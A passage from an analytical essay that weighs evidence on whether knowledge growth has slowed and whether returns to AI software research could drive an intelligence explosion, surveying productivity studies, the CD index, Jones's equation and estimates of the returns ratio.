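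More recent sceptics cite experiments. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) states that every test of self-improvement so far has produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then a plateau. Diminishing returns below the threshold would produce this pattern, but so would systems that were still worse at AI research than the people who built them. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about systems that are better at it than those people.

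### How far growth would have to go

Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, because even mild diminishing returns compound over many rounds and every real process eventually reaches a limit. He gives the example of world population, whose growth once looked hyperbolic but which may level off at about 11 billion, seven times its size in 1900. Genewein and colleagues agree that hyperbolic growth would bend into an S-curve, but they say nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research. A limit just above the human level would prevent a singularity, but one a thousand times higher would prevent only a mathematical singularity.

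In the discussion under *Summary*, a reader asked why growth has to last so long, since people would lose control of events soon after machines surpassed them. The reply was that a short burst would resemble the rise in population, which was impressive but did not break with earlier history. This reply seems hasty, because a sevenfold rise in population is a poor guide to the effects of a sevenfold rise in machine intelligence.

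Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they find much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change what AI can do within a short time. Thorstad rejects this shift to a weaker claim. In an interview with Haimes recorded in October 2025, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said that everyone had agreed on accelerating growth until very recently, and that defenders now use the word "weak" to back away from what they had claimed. He also acknowledged that some critics had built counter-models.

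Thorstad is right that the weak hypothesis is a different claim and needs its own argument. But the usage of "singularity" was never as settled as he suggests, since several of the nine meanings Sandberg collected do not require acceleration. Evidence against the strong hypothesis also does not rule out a shorter burst of progress that is still too fast for people to predict or manage.

### Agreement with those who want a new paradigm

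Allen and Greaves agree with Alexander that science at its present pace will not lead to a singularity. But they think brain science must speed up before anyone can build the decisive machines, while Alexander expects the machines to cause the speed-up. Chollet also thinks new paradigms matter most, and advises researchers to found new fields instead of working through old ones. But he applies his model of discovery to paradigms too. Each one makes new discoveries possible, and the next important paradigm is harder to find, so even a series of them produces only linear progress. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves requires the series to produce faster than linear progress.

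Other sceptics think a singularity requires something narrower, a new AI method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that language models trained on their own output will not bring a singularity soon. It says they also need a way to construct explicit models of how things work, and an independent check on the results. A system that lacked both and still kept making verified discoveries across changing fields would refute this argument.

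## Has the growth of knowledge slowed?

Kurzweil thinks knowledge growth is still speeding up, Alexander thinks it stopped speeding up around 1960, and Chollet thinks it is roughly linear. All measures of knowledge growth are indirect, and their results seem to conflict, but they often measure different things. For example, a field can produce more each year while producing less per researcher and advancing at a steady percentage rate.

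### The number of papers

The literature has long grown exponentially. In the 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated that it doubled every ten to fifteen years, and said this could not last because scientists would eventually outnumber people. In 2021, the information scientist Lutz Bornmann and colleagues combined four databases and estimated that the literature had grown by an average of 4.1% a year since the beginnings of modern science, doubling about every 17 years. Wang, Kang and colleagues also found exponential growth when they analyzed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 in *Knowledge does not explode but increases linearly over time* (2023).

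One estimate does suggest acceleration. In 2015 Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz found that the scientific literature's annual growth rate rose from under 1% before the middle of the eighteenth century to 2 or 3% by the world wars, and to 8 or 9% afterward. But they measured the literature by counting the works from each year that recent papers cite. Researchers mostly cite recent work, so this method overstates growth in the last period.

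Paper counts show that research has grown greatly, but they are a poor measure of how much anyone learned, since the number of papers also rises when universities hire more staff or reward them for publishing more. Even if paper counts did measure knowledge, 4.1% a year is a constant growth rate, so it wouldn't contradict Alexander.

### Important innovations per head

A list of important innovations leaves out trivial papers. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used a published history of science and technology that listed 8,583 events, 7,198 of them since the end of the Dark Ages, and divided the number of events per year by world population. The fitted curve peaked in 1873 and then fell throughout the twentieth century. Huebner concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit, with 85% of worthwhile development complete in 2004 and 95% due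 by 2038.

The history's two compilers chose which events to include, so Huebner also counted US patents per head of the US population, which peaked around 1915. An article in Reason (2005) pointed out that this rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999, which doesn't look like the approach to a limit.

Dividing by population also changes the question from how many innovations the world produces to how many it produces per person. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population grew faster. Multiplying the fitted curve by world population gives about 23 important events a year in 1873, 41 in 1980 and 36 in 2000, so the total peaked about a century later than the rate per person. Huebner's curve for the accumulated level of technology stayed close to an exponential until the mid-twentieth century, then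 fell noticeably below it. That is near Alexander's date, but Huebner's curve had grown by a steady 0.7% a year until then, so the slowdown did not interrupt a long acceleration.

According to Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprint of a *New Scientist* article, the futurist John Smart objected that more and more innovation happens "under the hood", inside machines, where people no longer notice it. Huebner answered that anything historians of technology fail to notice is probably minor. The list itself can't settle the disagreement, because modern processors and Victorian steam engines alike contain thousands of improvements that no general history would mention. A review quoted in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, suggested another explanation, that people care less about new technology once it meets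 most of their needs.

A much larger list of innovations contradicts a nineteenth-century peak, at least for the United States. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) used language models to identify 54,079 technological innovations up to 1999 from Wikipedia. Innovations per head rose steadily in the United States for two centuries, stagnated in Britain after its great age of industry, and fell in Germany and France after the Second World War.

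Wikipedia may have the same bias toward recent events as Kurzweil's lists of milestones, which would exaggerate recent growth. Buera and colleagues found that their counts agree with patent counts across countries between 1970 and 1999, but this check cannot reveal a bias between centuries. A two-author reference book may have the opposite problem, because its authors have limited space for each decade, so the number of events per head falls automatically as population grows. Lists like these depend too much on the compiler's choices to show when an acceleration ended.

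### Disruptive papers and patents

Citations offer a way to judge importance without a compiler. The CD index measures how far a paper displaces the work it builds on. If a paper is disruptive, later authors should cite it without also citing its sources. Taking all papers published within, say, five years of the original, the index is:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the original but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. If F is 6 and B and R are each 2, the score is 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1.

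In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that average disruptiveness had fallen for decades. Many people took this as proof that science was slowing. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced most of the decline to faults in the databases.

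The problem is papers with no recorded references. Their B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives them a perfect score of 1. Such entries were common among older papers and became rarer as record-keeping improved, which pulled the average down. A bug in the plotting software left these scores, almost a million in one database of papers, out of the charts of the index's distribution, but the averages still included them. Holst and colleagues checked random samples of the original documents and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did contain references. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost disappears for papers and becomes much smaller for patents.

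They also examined a check from the original study, which shuffles the citations at random but keeps the number for each paper the same. The decline appeared in the shuffled data too, although random citations contain no information about which papers were disruptive.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding with a statistical model that separates the effect of missing references from the effect of time. The model still shows a decline, but it is small at first. The average paper from 1969 scores only 0.013 lower on disruptiveness than one from the mid-1940s, while a paper with no recorded references scores 0.69 higher than other papers.

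Other researchers have found declines in single fields and with other measures. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), which inventories this literature, includes a study of 463,000 physics papers that found a decline starting around the 1960s, using a measure constructed differently from the CD index. This is better evidence than another calculation of the CD index on the same databases. But changes in citation habits could affect many of these measures at once. For example, when reference lists get longer, later authors are more likely to cite one of a paper's sources, which lowers the paper's CD score even if its content is just as original.

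Even if the index's critics are wrong about the data and disruptiveness really did fall, the index measures an average per paper, not a rate of progress. If the share of highly disruptive papers halves while the total number of papers quadruples, scientists publish twice as many highly disruptive papers. A fall in the index therefore can't show that knowledge growth has slowed.

### Knowledge as a citation network

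Wang and colleagues tried to measure the total amount of knowledge instead of an average. They treated publications as points in a network linked by citations, and calculated an index of how much the network's structure reduces uncertainty compared with the same points unlinked. From 1920 to 2020 the number of publications grew exponentially, but the index rose almost in a straight line. Within single disciplines it also followed a straight line, though the slope occasionally became steeper or shallower. About 9% of the publications accounted for 91% of the index.

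Wang and colleagues inferred that the "knowledge explosion" is really an explosion of information, and that a singularity may not be achievable soon. However, they also simulated two kinds of random network, and the index rose in a straight line there too when the number of points grew exponentially. They saw this as a sign of a universal pattern. It is at least as good a reason to doubt the index, since the random networks contain no knowledge. As with the shuffled citations, the trend may reflect how networks grow rather than what scientists discovered.

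As further evidence, they noted that the time between stating a mathematical conjecture and proving it had not changed significantly in sixty years. That figure leaves out conjectures that are still unproved, and it doesn't account for how many more mathematicians were working on the ones that were proved.

### More research for the same growth

Economists usually avoid these difficulties by asking what research achieves in practice. In the most influential study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple identity:

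growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate, and more researchers produce faster growth. Many standard models of economic growth assume this.

They counted researchers by dividing spending on research by the wages of highly educated workers. The result is the number of such workers the money could have hired, even though laboratories spent some of it on equipment. This method also partly allows for falling talent, because less able researchers should earn less and so add less to the total.

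In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Over the same period, the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that labour and capital do not explain, fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, almost entirely because effort rose and growth did not rise with it.

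A total for the whole economy might be misleading. Perhaps researchers are as productive as ever within each line of products, but the economy has more and more lines among which to divide them. For this reason, Bloom and colleagues also looked at narrow fields where they could measure both effort and results:

| What they measured | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | 6.8% |
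| Crop yields from better seed | about 5% |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| A sample of US companies, on average | about 10% |
| The US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

Computer chips are the clearest case because the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% or so a year for more than four decades. The 18-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites therefore means that research productivity halved about every ten years. The size of the rise depends on which spending counts. It is 8-fold if only the share of each company's research that went into semiconductors counts, and 26-fold under a broader definition. It is 347-fold for Intel alone, but Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

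Duplicated work among researchers could explain part of the fall in US research productivity, but not all of it. If doubling the number of researchers adds only about 40% to useful effort because some repeat one another's work, productivity still fell more than eightfold.

A more serious limitation is how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. They count each improvement of a fixed percentage as one idea, and they concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Under this definition, a discovery that adds the same absolute amount as an earlier one counts as a smaller idea because it builds on a higher base. This matters a great deal for chips, since the effort per added transistor fell even though the effort per doubling rose.

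### Whether ideas are really the problem

Several economists accept that growth now takes more research but deny that ideas have become scarce. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separately examined how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They used patents as a measure of ideas and matched them to 1977–2021 records of all US private companies with employees.

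The first link had not weakened. Patents per dollar of research rose, as did heavily cited and "breakthrough" patents per dollar. Doubling research spending typically brought a company about 20% more patents in the 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. Earlier researchers had seen patents per dollar fall partly because they studied publicly listed companies, which account for a shrinking share of patents.

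The second link also held, since companies whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker. But the growth not explained by patents and the other measured factors declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

This is good evidence against a simple shortage of patentable ideas, but the amount of invention in each patent can vary. If companies began splitting one invention into several patents, patents per dollar would rise without any change in the rate of discovery. The steady link between patents and growth makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that the ideas most important for growth may be unpatented, and that these could have become harder to find.

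Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) observe in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that companies spent more on research, as though it still paid off. If research productivity were falling by 8 to 10% a year, managers should have complained and cut their budgets. In census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the extra revenue from an additional dollar of accumulated research roughly doubled.

They attribute the contrast with flat productivity to rivalry between companies. One company's better product makes another's obsolete, so each innovation earns money for a shorter time. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet for personal computers, faced more than 18 rivals within a few years and lost its lead to Lotus in 1983. Because the winner's gain is partly the loser's loss, private returns can rise while the whole economy gets less from each researcher. Their finding is therefore compatible with that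 of Bloom and colleagues.

Another possible cause is a shortage of equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated how US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 depended on researchers and on research capital, such as laboratories and instruments. They found that the two are poor substitutes and that patent output per researcher rose by about 1% a year. They think research capital is scarce, rather than ideas.

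All of these studies are consistent with research spending having risen without a matching rise in productivity growth, and the dispute is about why. In the data that Fort and colleagues assembled, research spending tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

### Productivity that grows by constant additions

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, question the assumption that steady growth should mean a constant percentage increase each year. They compared the usual exponential model of total factor productivity (TFP) with an additive model, in which TFP rises by a constant amount each year. They fitted both models to US data from 1947 to 1983 and extended them to 2019. The exponential model predicted far too much growth, while the additive model was close.

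A short calculation with their figures shows how the same record can look steady or slowing. TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.025 every year:

| Year | TFP | Added that year | Growth that year | TFP if growth had stayed at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| 1967 | 1.50 | 0.025 | 1.7% | 1.64 |
| 1987 | 2.00 | 0.025 | 1.3% | 2.69 |
| 2007 | 2.50 | 0.025 | 1.0% | 4.40 |
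| 2022 | 2.88 | 0.025 | 0.9% | 6.37 |

The third column shows no slowdown, but growth in the fourth falls by almost two-thirds. The first doubling takes 40 years and the second would take 80. Economists have spent decades trying to explain why productivity growth slowed after the 1960s. On the additive view, the slowdown needs no explanation, because they should never have expected a constant percentage growth rate.

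The statistical evidence for the additive model is fairly strong. Jones and colleagues began with a 90% probability on the exponential model and updated it as each year's data arrived. The data up to 1960 did not distinguish between the two models, but by 2022 nearly all the probability had shifted to the additive one. Its squared errors in forecasting US productivity ten years ahead were less than half those of the exponential model. It also did better in almost all of the 23 countries they studied, and it fitted the record of Taiwan, a famous case of rapid growth. The evidence from China was ambiguous. Jones and colleagues say that a gentle upward curve would also be consistent with the data, so they do not claim that productivity follows a perfectly straight line.

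Whether technology grows by a constant amount also depends on the scale used to measure it. Economists sometimes treat technology as a multiplier on the number of workers instead of on all output. If capital earns a third of income, this measure equals TFP raised to the power 1.5, and it rises by larger and larger amounts over the same years. But its percentage growth rate is always 1.5 times that of TFP, so the rate falls just as steeply. The fall in percentage growth is therefore a firmer finding than the constant increase.

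Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the additive model does not remove the puzzle that Bloom and colleagues found. Counting absolute gains makes chip research look more productive over time, but research across the whole economy still looks less productive. If the yearly addition to TFP has stayed about the same since the 1930s while research effort rose 23-fold, each unit of effort now adds about one twenty-third as much as it did then.

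In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, constant additions to knowledge mean that the growth exponent p is about 0 if k is constant. But k should have risen with the number of researchers. If it did, p must be below 0, meaning that existing knowledge made further progress harder and the growing workforce only just made up for it.

### Whether there was an acceleration to restart

No credible measure shows knowledge growth speeding up in percentage terms in recent decades. On this point Alexander is right and Kurzweil's stronger claim fails, at least for the period before AI took part in research. Productivity is the best evidence because it measures results, but it can miss some of them, since a mathematical proof may never affect output and a discovery may take decades to do so.

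The date of the break is much less certain. In the US data of Jones and colleagues, the yearly addition to TFP was fairly constant from 1890 until the 1930s, roughly tripled by 1950, and has stayed near that level since. They also cite earlier work by Philippon, who found straight-line growth from 1650 to 1830, a steeper line from 1830 to 1930, and a still steeper one afterwards. This resembles Hanson's series of jumps more than a smooth acceleration that ended when population growth slowed. Percentage growth rose towards the middle of the twentieth century and later fell, which fits Alexander's date, but a single jump in the yearly addition, followed by constant additions, produces the same pattern.

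The rise in research effort makes a further slowdown likely unless a new source of researchers appears, as Alexander's argument implies. The forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, however, argues that people also get better at finding ideas, and that over the long run this has usually outweighed the growing difficulty, with the recent slowdown as the exception. History before 1900 somewhat supports this view, but measurements since the 1930s do not.

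How much machine researchers could achieve depends on why research productivity has fallen. If ideas have become harder to find, machines will face the same difficulty, as Thorstad argues. If companies are learning less from one another, or their innovations cancel out, many more machine-made inventions could raise patent counts and profits without doing much for growth. If laboratories lack equipment, adding machine researchers alone will help only a little.

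A new paradigm could also raise growth without making it accelerate again. Suppose that machine researchers made the yearly addition to TFP ten times larger, a bigger increase than any on record. With TFP at about 3, growth would jump from 0.8% to 8% a year. But if the addition then stayed constant, TFP would double in 12 years and growth would fall to 4%.

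## How large the returns to AI research must be

Whether machine researchers would keep speeding up progress depends on how much research each improvement in AI adds and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Economists use an equation to compare these two effects.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. It can explain why growth stayed roughly steady in the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially:

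dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that scales the rate of progress. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because some researchers repeat one another's work. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress, but with λ at 0.6 it raises the rate by about 52%. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β at 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles.

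If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth exponent p is 1 − β, so growth slows down. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, A eventually grows exponentially too, at λ/β times that number's growth rate.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* shows what changes when AI does all the research. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that a given amount of computing power can do. The research workforce is then computing power, C, multiplied by A. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives:

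dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic (p > 1) exactly when λ is larger than β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio. The ratio is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so they can estimate it from past data.

Some papers, like Ord's, use r for the growth exponent. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the growth exponent is 1.1 and the returns ratio is 1.2. The threshold for accelerating growth is 1 for both, so a reader who confuses them will still know whether growth accelerates but will get its speed wrong.

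*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean one driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. An explosion is harder to achieve under that restriction. If the stock of chips doubled whenever software did, r would only have to exceed 0.5. If the stock instead grew at its own steady rate and r were 0.8, software growth would settle at a constant exponential rate, four times that of the chips.

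### Growth on either side of the threshold

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes one year, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5. The doubling gives the AI company twice as many machine researchers, which speeds up progress by 52%, but the remaining ideas are harder, which reduces that faster rate by 29%. The percentage growth rate ends up about 7% higher, and each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 7.5 years, and efficiency reaches infinity at about year 15.

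If duplication is worse, with λ at 0.4 and β still at 0.5, twice as many researchers speed up progress by only 32%, which is too little to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. The growth rate then falls by about 7% with each doubling. The first ten doublings take about 14 years and the next ten about 28, and growth keeps slowing after that.

The returns ratio shows which side of the threshold a field is on, but not how fast growth would accelerate. Each row of this table has r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one year:

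| λ | β | Ten doublings take | Curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 6.3 years | year 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 7.5 years | year 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 8.6 years | year 29 |

Past data rarely show which row is right. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that when research effort and technology both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. In the US productivity data it studied, the two series moved so closely together that 67 years of figures were only about as useful for separating the exponents as three independent observations. An estimate of r can therefore show whether an explosion is possible, but its date remains almost completely uncertain.

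Even if the ratio r is below 1, progress could be rapid for a while. A company that can train a leading AI model has enough chips to run a very large number of copies of it, so the research workforce would jump once AI could do all the research. Forethought put the doubling time of AI software at about six months in 2025 and guessed that this jump might cut it to a month or two. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress would slow throughout, yet software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months. If r were 3, the same four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Both calculations ignore duplicated effort.

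### Estimates of the returns ratio

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and colleagues' best data came from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes and estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests. The resulting r was 0.83, a little below the threshold.

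Epoch AI, the research group behind the work, also looked at image recognition, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), linear programming, and programs that solve logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Its central estimates for all four were above 1, but none was significantly above 1. For each field it had only one figure for output, the average rate of improvement, and it measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. It gave more weight to chess because the data were better.

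Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same method for language models, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares their results with earlier ones, including an estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden from 2025. The main figures are:

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
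|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | wide |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | wide |
| Erdil and colleagues | Satisfiability | 3.5 | wide |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
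| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software as a whole | none given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with chips fixed |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are far from independent. Three concern image recognition, and several rely on counts of papers or authors. The estimate for language models is the only one in the table whose whole range is above 1, but its measure of effort is among the weakest.

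Forethought based its range of 1 to 4 partly on judgement. Eth and Davidson started from figures like those above and raised them for two reasons. Better training methods combine with improvements made after training, such as tools and fine-tuning, which might double r. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because past software research benefited from a growing supply of chips. They expect r to fall eventually, since software on a fixed set of chips must approach some physical limit, where r would be zero. An explosion would end when r dropped below 1.

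Other fields give very different values. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 when they repeated the analysis. For computer chips, r was around 5, since the 21 doublings under Moore's law took only about four doublings of yearly research effort. Forethought reports similar or higher figures for computing hardware. The returns diminished, as Thorstad says, but they stayed far above what acceleration would need if chips could design and build their successors without delay. This contrast supports the view that AI research might accelerate by itself even if research in general could not.

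### Why the estimates are weak

Research effort is hard to count. Language models depend on ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition, so a count of papers on language misses some of the work behind these models. Ho and Whitfill point out that university research has probably grown more slowly than company research. Including university research would lower the measured growth of effort and so raise the estimate of r.

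As a check, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Each year, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on computing 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from counting papers. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates would fall below 1 if the supply of computing power for experiments were fixed. However, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two methods to test whether limited computing power would be an obstacle and got opposite answers.

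A more serious problem with the US figures is that Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. This doesn't show that research is useless, because researcher numbers and productivity both rose steadily, which makes cause and effect hard to identify. But anyone who relies on an r of 0.25 or 0.32 needs other reasons to believe that the number of researchers affects productivity.

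The choice of what to measure also affects r. Measuring the square of efficiency instead of efficiency would double r without any change in the software. The threshold of 1 applies only if A is measured so that doubling it doubles the research that the same chips can do. Several of the estimates do not meet this condition. The image recognition estimate is based on the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate is based on the amount of data needed. Training that needs less computing power or data may allow a company to build a better system, but it does not directly let the company run more copies of the one it has.

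Finally, Jones designed his equation for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, that number could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that an unlimited workforce would make unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

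### More researchers and more capable researchers

Jones's equation also treats every researcher as a number of identical units. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Efficiency gains alone can produce more copies, but there may be tasks that none of the copies can do.

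Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. People do the remaining tasks, and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

Suppose that efficiency improves very quickly but capability does not. The automated tasks soon cost almost nothing, and the people doing the others hold everything back. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. The activities that improve most slowly account for more and more of the total cost, until they set the pace of the whole. How severe the effect is depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Tadepalli describes this with a number σ, which is 0 if every task needs a fixed proportion of the work. The most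 that unlimited computing power could then achieve, as a multiple of what the people could do without AI, is:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit with σ at 0 | Limit with σ at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 130,000 |

The limit of 10 in the middle column matches Thorstad's example of a bottleneck. Tadepalli's main calculation uses a σ of 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's economic model of automation. No one has measured σ for AI research, and the results in the table depend heavily on it.

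The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, growth can explode even if people always keep some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. Some economists, by contrast, have treated full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

Making AI more capable without making it more efficient is not enough either. If a company employs 1,000 people and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, the total can never exceed the work of 2,000 people, even if AI learns to do every task, because the same computing power is only spread over more tasks. Better efficiency has the same effect as population growth in Kremer's model because it adds researchers.

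A software intelligence explosion therefore needs two ratios above 1. The efficiency ratio is r for the cost of running AI. The capability ratio is how many times the limit in the table doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Whether growth accelerates in the long run depends on the lower ratio, so a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other.

### Tadepalli's estimates

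Tadepalli estimated that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while the staff of leading AI companies becomes about 2.4 times as large. The estimated efficiency ratio is therefore 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of staff, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Estimating the capability ratio takes more steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is how long a task can take a person before an AI system's success rate falls to 50%. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. Tadepalli then used the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These estimates give a ratio of 3.45, with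 a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The capability ratio looks comfortably above 1, but the evidence is limited. The estimate of how work divides among longer tasks is based on the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Counting every task over one hour instead would lower the ratio to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 alone would also lower it to about 1.4. With both changes, the ratio would be about 0.5, and the tasks left to people would prevent an explosion.

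To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for six inputs from ranges based on published evidence. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. In 37%, only the capability ratio was above 1, in 7% only the efficiency ratio was, and in the remaining 7% neither was. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and too focused on the past to support a precise probability, even if the model is right. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out the complete automation of research and any explosion driven by AI that judges what to study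 better than the best people do. Including these could make an explosion more likely.

In the model, a limit that kept the efficiency ratio at or below 1 would prevent an explosion, however quickly capability improved. At the central estimate, this would mean lowering the ratio by only about 6%. But the interval around that estimate runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator would not know whether 6% was far too little or whether any limit was needed.

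### The measurement that would help most

Tadepalli calculated that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Existing estimates of this rate disagree by more than a factor of ten. Tadepalli combined four of them, and each would give a different efficiency ratio by itself:

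| Evidence | Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gave half the weight to the cost of running models, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can afford, and divided the rest equally. This is a sensible choice, but weighting all four equally would lower the ratio from 1.07 to 0.92, taking it below the threshold.

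The growth rate of research effort, which accounts for another 11% of the uncertainty, is also unsettled. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by only about 23% a year. If staff numbers are the right measure of research effort, the efficiency ratio is about 4.4. The data also cover different periods, since the staff figures mostly begin in late 2022 and the figures for the cost of running models cover April 2024 to November 2025.

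The most useful new figure would be how much less computing power leading models need each year to do a fixed set of research tasks equally well. The cost estimate in the table comes from a few open-weight models, whose prices outsiders can see. AI companies could measure the reduction in computing power directly on their own best systems. Comparing it with their research effort over the same months would remove the mismatch in dates. Ho and Whitfill also suggest controlled experiments, for example to find out how much past progress came from better training data instead of better algorithms. They think a large contribution from data could make a software intelligence explosion less likely.

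## How short each round of improvement must become

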